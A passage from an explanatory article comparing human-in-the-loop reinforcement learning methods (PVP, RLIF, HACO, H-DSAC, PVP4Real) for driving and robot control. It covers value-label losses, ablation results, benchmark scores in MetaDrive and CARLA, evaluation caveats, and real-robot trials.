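| PVP | No label, only a TD target | Value of −1 | Value of +1 |
| RLIF | Reward of −1 | Not used | Reward of 0 |

RLIF also doesn't assume the human's correction is good. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A method that imitates the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment, and PVP would also give that braking a value of +1. RLIF instead lowers the value of whatever made the braking necessary.

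In simulation, Luo and colleagues tested this with programs as supervisors, some of them very poor at the task. On a two-legged walking task where a good policy scores 100, a supervisor that scored about 20 trained an RLIF agent to 103 and an HG-DAgger agent to 12. But this supervisor used a separate estimate of how well the robot was doing to decide when to intervene, so it could judge walking much better than it could walk. When it intervened at random, the RLIF agent scored only 19. RLIF therefore suits people who recognise mistakes more reliably than they correct them. With a human supervisor, a real robot arm learned in 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole with a success rate of 100 percent.

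Luo and colleagues didn't test RLIF on driving or compare it with PVP. With an attentive and skilled supervisor, PVP should have an advantage because it gets more information from each takeover. Three seconds of human driving give it 60 labels, including 30 examples of what to do, while RLIF gets a single negative reward and has to learn the right action from later experience.

### How the labels keep values bounded

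Multiplying out the squares shows how the label loss is related to an older method:

J_PV = E[ Q(s, a_h)² + Q(s, a_n)² + 2 + 2(Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h)) ]

The last term, 2(Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h)), is the loss from *conservative Q-learning* (CQL), which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020 for learning from recorded data. An agent that can't try out its actions tends to overestimate the value of some of them. CQL counters this by lowering the values of actions the current policy would choose, according to the documentation of the d3rlpy software library. In PVP, the term lowers the value of the agent's proposed action and raises that of the human's action.

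By itself, this term keeps falling as the two values move apart, so training can push them apart indefinitely. The squared terms in PVP's loss penalise large positive or negative values, and the two effects balance at +1 and −1.

When Peng and colleagues replaced PVP's label loss with the plain CQL term in CARLA, the success rate fell from 0.73 to 0.27. The values grew much larger, and it became hard to distinguish the values of the human's actions from those of the agent's. The agent also quickly learned to take extreme actions.

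HACO, which has no bound either, is an example of how this can affect driving. Peng and colleagues took HACO and PVP agents from several stages of training and tested them on a straight road in CARLA, where steering should stay close to zero. HACO's steering became less stable and drifted further off centre as training went on, while PVP's agents kept to their lane.

### What each design choice contributes

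Peng and colleagues tested PVP's other design choices in the same way, by changing one at a time and training a new agent in CARLA. *Route completion* is the average share of the route that the agent covers when driving alone.

| Version of PVP | Steps driven by the human | Route completion | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 6,600 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| With the simulator's reward added | 4,400 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
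| Without balanced sampling | 2,800 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Without the novice buffer | 4,200 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| With the plain CQL term | 8,000 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| With a stochastic policy | 12,300 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The full method did best, but the ranking of the altered versions means little. Peng and colleagues report the spread over repeated runs for the full method (0.08) but not for the altered versions. The altered versions' success rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each was tested on 15 drives. If so, 0.27 and 0.20 differ by only one drive, while 0.73 and 0.33 differ by six.

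*Balanced sampling* means drawing half of each training batch from the human buffer. If 5 percent of the stored steps are human, a batch of 100 drawn uniformly would contain about five human steps, whereas PVP's batches always contain 50. The difference matters most for brief manoeuvres such as pulling away from a standstill, which HACO's agents sometimes forgot. Suppose 1,000 of 20,000 stored steps are human, and 20 of those show the supervisor pulling away. On average, uniform sampling would include one of those 20 steps in every ten batches, and balanced sampling would include one in every batch. In a test without balanced sampling, training was unstable and success dropped. The human also drove less than half as many steps in that test as with the full method, so some of the drop may come from having fewer demonstrations.

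Like PVP, IWR and RLPD use equal sampling. RLinf's *Reinforcement Learning with Prior Data (RLPD)* describes RLPD, the learning algorithm used in RLIF, as taking half of each batch from demonstrations and half from the agent's own experience.

Removing the novice buffer discards everything the agent did on its own, as HG-DAgger does, and leaves only the human's steps for TD learning. A test in MetaDrive kept the labels but removed TD learning altogether. The success rate fell from 0.857 to 0.220, although the human drove nearly as many steps (13,500 compared with 14,600). IWR achieved a higher rate, 0.465, by imitation, but it had far more human data. The labels don't seem to be enough by themselves, and much of PVP's success seems to depend on spreading them to other states.

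The version with a stochastic policy had the lowest success rate and needed the most human driving. Supervisors complained of jitter and sudden swerves, as they had with HACO. Switching HACO from its usual stochastic policy to a deterministic one lowered its success rate in CARLA from 0.40 to 0.20, so steady steering isn't enough on its own. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) returns to a stochastic policy and replaces each label with a probability distribution concentrated at +1 or −1.

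The most surprising result is that adding the simulator's reward made the agent worse. In MetaDrive, the success rate was also lower with the reward (0.755 compared with 0.857), though the car crashed less in training (30 crashes compared with about 77). One might expect a reward to help at the end of a drive, because in standard TD3 the target for the last step is just the reward. Without one, the target is 0 whether the car arrives or leaves the road.

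Peng and colleagues suggest that the reward may not match what people want from a driver. Another possible explanation is that the reward and the labels differ in scale. Without a reward, the size of the labels hardly matters, because labels of +10 and −10 would multiply every value by ten and leave the ranking of actions the same. With a reward of about one point per metre, a few seconds of good driving are worth dozens of points, while the label loss still pulls the value of the human's action towards +1. The two losses then have incompatible targets for the same action. Using larger labels or a smaller reward would test this explanation.

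## Judging the trained driver

During training, someone is always ready to take over. In the tests the agent drives alone, and the simulator scores its driving.

### Test scenes and metrics

Peng and colleagues trained their MetaDrive agents in 50 scenes and tested them in 50 others. MetaDrive builds each scene at random from blocks such as curves, ramps, roundabouts and intersections, then adds heavy traffic, traffic cones and parked vehicles. The agent receives a vector of sensor readings and no camera image.

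In CARLA, the agent receives a bird's-eye image of 84 by 84 pixels. All the driving is on one map, Town01. The start and length of the route vary between episodes, but there is no separate test set, so the CARLA scores don't show how the agent would drive in a town it wasn't trained in.

MetaDrive's test scenes are new to the agent, but they come from the same generator as the training scenes. In *MetaDrive*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) found that agents trained on a single map did much worse on unseen maps, and that this gap closed as the number of training maps grew. However, training on more generated maps didn't improve the agents' performance on real traffic scenes from Waymo's recordings. A good MetaDrive score is therefore evidence that an agent can handle new layouts of a familiar kind, but only weak evidence that it can handle real roads.

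Besides success rate and route completion, Peng and colleagues report two measures. The *return* is the total reward the simulator gives over a drive. The *episodic safety cost* is the average number of crashes per test drive, counted by time step as in training. In this version of MetaDrive a collision doesn't end the drive, so an agent can hit two cars, reach its destination and still count as successful.

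### Scores in MetaDrive and CARLA

These are the MetaDrive results with a keyboard:

| Method | Human steps | Total steps | Return | Crashes per test drive | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | – | 1,000,000 | 387 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| TD3 | – | 1,000,000 | 318 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| PPO | – | 1,000,000 | 335 | 3.41 | 0.69 |
| Behavioural cloning | 30,000 | – | 113 | 2.17 | 0.073 |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 116 | 1.98 | 0.045 |
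| IWR | 35,800 | 45,000 | 226 | 1.46 | 0.465 |
| HACO | 19,200 | 40,000 | 143 | 1.65 | 0.139 |
| PVP | 14,600 | 40,000 | 354 | 0.90 | 0.857 |
| Human driving | 30,000 | – | 348 | 0.39 | 0.97 |

PVP did far better than the other methods that learn from people, and it used the least human driving. Its lead over SAC in success rate is too small to mean much, because SAC's rate varied by 0.18 between runs and PVP's by 0.04. SAC also had slightly fewer crashes per drive and a higher return. The higher return matters less, because return depends heavily on road length and traffic density, which is why Li and colleagues recommend success rate. PVP's advantage over SAC is that it reached about the same standard with a twenty-fifth of the driving and no reward.

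PVP's agent reached its destination more often than TD3, but it had nearly twice as many crashes per drive. It also had more than twice as many crashes per drive as the human driver.

In CARLA, the human-in-the-loop methods each trained for 24,000 steps, with a steering wheel as the control device:

| Method | Human steps | Route completion | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5,000 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
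| HG-DAgger | 6,800 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| IWR | 5,700 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| HACO | 4,800 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| PVP | 6,600 | 0.92 | 0.73 |

PVP again did best, but here it used more human driving than IWR or HACO. If each test consisted of 15 drives, as again seems likely from the scores, PVP's lead over IWR in success rate is two drives. Its lead in route completion is more convincing because that measure also counts partly finished routes.

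In the PVP study, PPO and TD3 never reached a destination in CARLA, even after a million steps. But when Li, Peng and Zhou tested HACO in CARLA, they also tested PPO, and after 500,000 training steps it had a success rate of 0.35 in a town it hadn't trained in. They used a different reward and a smaller image network, so PPO's failure in the PVP study may be due more to the set-up than to the difficulty of the task. HACO had the same success rate in the unseen town after only 8,000 steps, and PVP has no comparable result.

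The last driving test used the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with two training scenes and one test scene. PVP learned the task in 20,000 steps, 1,200 of them taken by a human, while TD3 needed 300,000 steps to reach similar performance.

### Control devices and the two scores for HACO

Peng and colleagues repeated the MetaDrive comparison with HACO on three control devices:

| Device | Method | Human steps | Crashes per test drive | Success rate |
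|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | HACO | 21,200 | 1.45 | 0.355 |
| Wheel | PVP | 10,300 | 1.54 | 0.808 |
| Gamepad | HACO | 28,400 | 1.97 | 0.0 |
| Gamepad | PVP | 7,400 | 1.31 | 0.920 |
| Keyboard | HACO | 19,200 | 1.65 | 0.139 |
| Keyboard | PVP | 14,600 | 0.90 | 0.857 |

PVP worked with all three control devices. The agent it trained with the wheel had slightly more crashes per drive than HACO's, but it also drove further, judging by its higher return (337 compared with 250). The wheel had produced the fewest crashes during training, so a low crash count in training doesn't guarantee that the trained agent will drive safely.

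HACO's success rate depended much more on the device. Peng and colleagues attribute this to extreme inputs, which HACO's unbounded values reinforce. Such inputs are most common with a gamepad, less common with a keyboard and least common with a wheel, which fits the order of HACO's scores.

But the explanation doesn't cover the difference between the two studies of HACO. With a steering wheel, in the same benchmark, Li, Peng and Zhou had reported a success rate of 0.83. The known differences are:

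| | HACO's own study (2022) | HACO in the PVP study |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate with a wheel | 0.83 | 0.355 |
| Total steps | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| Steps driven by the human | 8,316 | 21,200 |
| Steps in each training batch | 1,024 | 128 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| CQL loss temperature | 10 | 1 |
| Repeated runs | 3 | No spread given |

The longer run should have helped HACO, so the cause is probably the settings or the supervision. The batch size could matter because HACO samples its stored steps uniformly. A batch of 1,024 contains on average eight times as many examples of a brief manoeuvre, such as pulling away from a standstill, as a batch of 128. The CQL loss temperature is used in the part of HACO's training that separates human actions from rejected ones, so a tenfold change could also have a large effect.

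The software may differ too. HACO's original code used the RLlib library, while Peng and colleagues wrote most of their code with Stable-Baselines3. They took some of their MetaDrive baselines from HACO's published code but don't say whether HACO was one of them.

The supervisor's habits are another possible cause. When Li, Peng and Zhou had people take over less often but for longer, HACO's success rate fell to 0.397 and its return to 220. The PVP study reported similar figures for HACO, 0.355 and 250. The human drove 53 percent of the steps in that study, compared with 28 percent in HACO's own. Because HACO's takeover cost applies only at the first step of each takeover, it learns less about what to avoid from a few long takeovers than from many short ones. Peng and colleagues don't report how long the takeovers lasted, so this explanation is a guess. They also don't discuss the earlier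 score of 0.83.

The two papers share three authors, so unfamiliarity with HACO is an unlikely explanation. Still, HACO at its best, with a wheel, scored 0.83, about the same as PVP's 0.808, and needed fewer steps and less human driving. It also had fewer crashes per test drive (0.79 against PVP's 1.54). On this evidence, PVP isn't clearly the better driver. Its more convincing advantage is robustness, since it scored above 0.8 with every device.

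### Best checkpoints and single runs

Peng and colleagues' scoring method also affects the comparison. They saved checkpoints (copies of the policy) during training, tested each one several times and reported the best checkpoint's score. A checkpoint can come first partly through luck, so this inflates the scores. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 0.80, and each gets 50 test drives. The best of the ten will score about 0.89 on average. Every method's score is inflated, but the effect is larger for methods that are erratic or have more checkpoints. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of scenes and scoring it on another would be fairer.

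Most of the human-in-the-loop baselines, including HG-DAgger, IWR and HACO, also have no reported spread over repeated runs, though PVP's keyboard and CARLA results do. Peng and colleagues repeated the pure reinforcement learning baselines five times but had too little human time to do the same for methods that need a supervisor.

Single runs in MetaDrive can be misleading. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports two batches of reinforcement learning runs with identical settings and no human supervisor. Each run got 50 test drives. On the hardest scenes, the rate of catastrophic failures ranged from 0 to 48 percent across runs, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. If success rates under human supervision vary as much, PVP's 39-point lead over IWR is probably real, but the 22-point difference between HACO's keyboard and wheel scores might not be.

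The human supervisor also adds variation. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had two operators watch 100 videos of failing robots five times each and mark when they would intervene. More than half of the interventions differed in timing by over a third of a second. At MetaDrive's ten steps a second, that is at least three steps, enough to change which of the agent's actions PVP labels as wrong.

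### Later comparisons in simulation

Replacing the person with a program makes repeated runs affordable. Peng, Liu and Zhou did this with PVP4Real, a version of PVP for real robots, in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*. PVP4Real keeps PVP's value network and adds an imitation term to the policy's loss:

J(φ) = −E[ Q(s, a) ] − E[ I(s) log π(a_h|s) ]

Here φ stands for the policy network's parameters, a in the first term is an action drawn from the policy, and I(s) is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. The first term favours actions with high Q-values, as in PVP. The second directly raises the probability of the human's action, so the policy can learn from it before the value network is accurate.

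The simulated supervisor was a PPO policy trained for 20 million steps, with a success rate of about 0.80. It took over whenever it gave the agent's action a probability density below 0.05. Over eight random seeds and 40,000 steps, PVP4Real completed the task more often than HACO, with less help from the supervisor. It also needed less help than plain PVP, but Peng, Liu and Zhou don't claim it drove better.

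For an outside check on PVP, the most useful study comes from Tianjin University. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, combined PVP's labels with a learner that estimates a whole distribution of values for each action. Their method, H-DSAC, gives each action a mean value Q and a standard deviation σ. Leaving aside a factor that controls how fast σ changes, the loss for a labelled action is:

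(y − Q)² / (2σ²) + log σ

The label y is +1 for the human's action and −1 for the rejected one. If σ were fixed, minimising this loss would be the same as minimising PVP's squared error. Because σ is learned, errors count less where the network is uncertain. TD learning spreads the distributions to other steps, again without a reward. The policy is stochastic, and an entropy bonus encourages varied actions.

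Li, Wang and colleagues tested H-DSAC against PVP in MetaDrive, using 20 training scenes, 10 test scenes and a steering wheel. This table compares their results with those of other studies:

| Study | Supervisor | PVP | HACO | IWR | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Peng and Zhou | Human, wheel | – | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Peng and colleagues | Human, keyboard | 0.857 | 0.139 | 0.465 | 0.045 |
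| Peng and colleagues | Human, wheel | 0.808 | 0.355 | – | – |
| Cai and colleagues | Program, 10,000 steps | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.33 | – |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | Human, wheel | 0.80 | – | 0.70 | 0.30 |

PVP's Tianjin result, averaged over three runs, is almost the same as the original wheel result, which is good evidence that PVP works outside the laboratory that invented it. The baselines' results vary much more. IWR's success rate ranges from 0.465 to 0.70 in the tests with human supervisors, and in Tianjin it was only 0.10 below PVP's. However, IWR needed more than twice as much human driving there (37,100 steps compared with 15,700) and had six times as many crashes per test drive.

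*Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* also reports 0.70 for IWR and 0.30 for HG-DAgger, but all its other figures for these two methods match the Tianjin figures exactly. Its figures evidently come from the same runs, so they don't count as further confirmation.

H-DSAC had a success rate of 0.83, too close to PVP's 0.80 to separate the two methods with three runs each and ten test scenes. Its advantage is clearer in safety, with 0.31 crashes per test drive compared with PVP's 0.65. Although PVP did badly in CARLA with a stochastic policy, H-DSAC's results show that such a policy can evidently work with a different value network. Li, Wang and colleagues didn't ask supervisors whether the car was tiring to watch, however.

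More recent work on robot arms often uses baselines other than PVP. Zhang and colleagues, for example, cite PVP as a method that assumes reliable human feedback, but they mainly compare their own method with RLIF, which it beats by 22 percent in task success.

### Real robots and a campus road

Peng, Liu and Zhou trained two real robots from scratch, a four-wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged Unitree Go2. Each task took 2,000 steps at five steps a second, or about seven minutes of supervision, and training finished within 15 minutes including overheads.

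In the first task, the delivery robot had to travel along a corridor 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide. Its only input was colour and depth images from the past second. Behavioural cloning, the only baseline on the robots, had about 2,000 steps of human driving to learn from, as many as PVP4Real's entire session. Each score is the success rate over 20 trials:

| Corridor test | Behavioural cloning | PVP4Real |
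|---|---|---|
| Driving the length of the empty corridor | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Passing a fixed obstacle | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Passing a walking person | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Stopping for a person who suddenly appears | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The cloned policy tended to get stuck in unfamiliar situations, such as facing a wall, and sometimes made emergency stops for no reason. It scored lowest in the empty corridor, perhaps because it had to drive the whole length without a failure, while each obstacle counted as a separate trial.

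In the second task, both robots had to follow a person and stay between one and five metres away. A separate program located the person in the camera image, so the policy received only the position and size of a box around them. PVP4Real scored between 0.80 and 1.00 on the delivery robot and 1.00 in all five tests on the Go2.

PVP4Real and behavioural cloning differed most when the person set off at a right angle to the Go2, which no one had demonstrated in training. PVP4Real succeeded every time and behavioural cloning never did. As with the drifting car, recordings of skilled driving contain few mistakes, but a robot that drives during training makes its own, and the supervisor shows it how to recover.

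This is strong evidence for learning from takeovers but weaker evidence for proxy values. HG-DAgger would also have collected those recoveries, and Peng, Liu and Zhou didn't run it on the robots. They didn't run plain PVP there either, so the results can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the imitation term.

Li, Wang and colleagues used H-DSAC to train an unmanned ground vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. Training ran for 100,000 steps at ten steps a second. They describe this as about two hours, but the step count works out at about two hours and 47 minutes. A separate system detected obstacles and converted them into 240 distance readings like MetaDrive's, so the policy didn't have to interpret raw images. The policy also received the next 30 checkpoints on the route.

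For the first 10,000 steps, the vehicle drove almost at random and the supervisor often took over. The vehicle then learned to drive straight, but at an unsteady speed. Takeovers rose again at around 50,000 steps, when it met more pedestrians, cyclists and traffic. By 80,000 steps, it could complete the training route without help.

On that route, it avoided a pedestrian during a left turn and stopped for another who was crossing the road. On a second route, which it hadn't trained on, it steered round an obstacle and a stationary vehicle and got through a busy intersection. Li, Wang and colleagues don't report a success rate or the number of test drives for the road tests, and they tested no other method there. The experiment shows that a vehicle can learn from proxy values on a real road in an afternoon, but not how reliably it drives afterwards.
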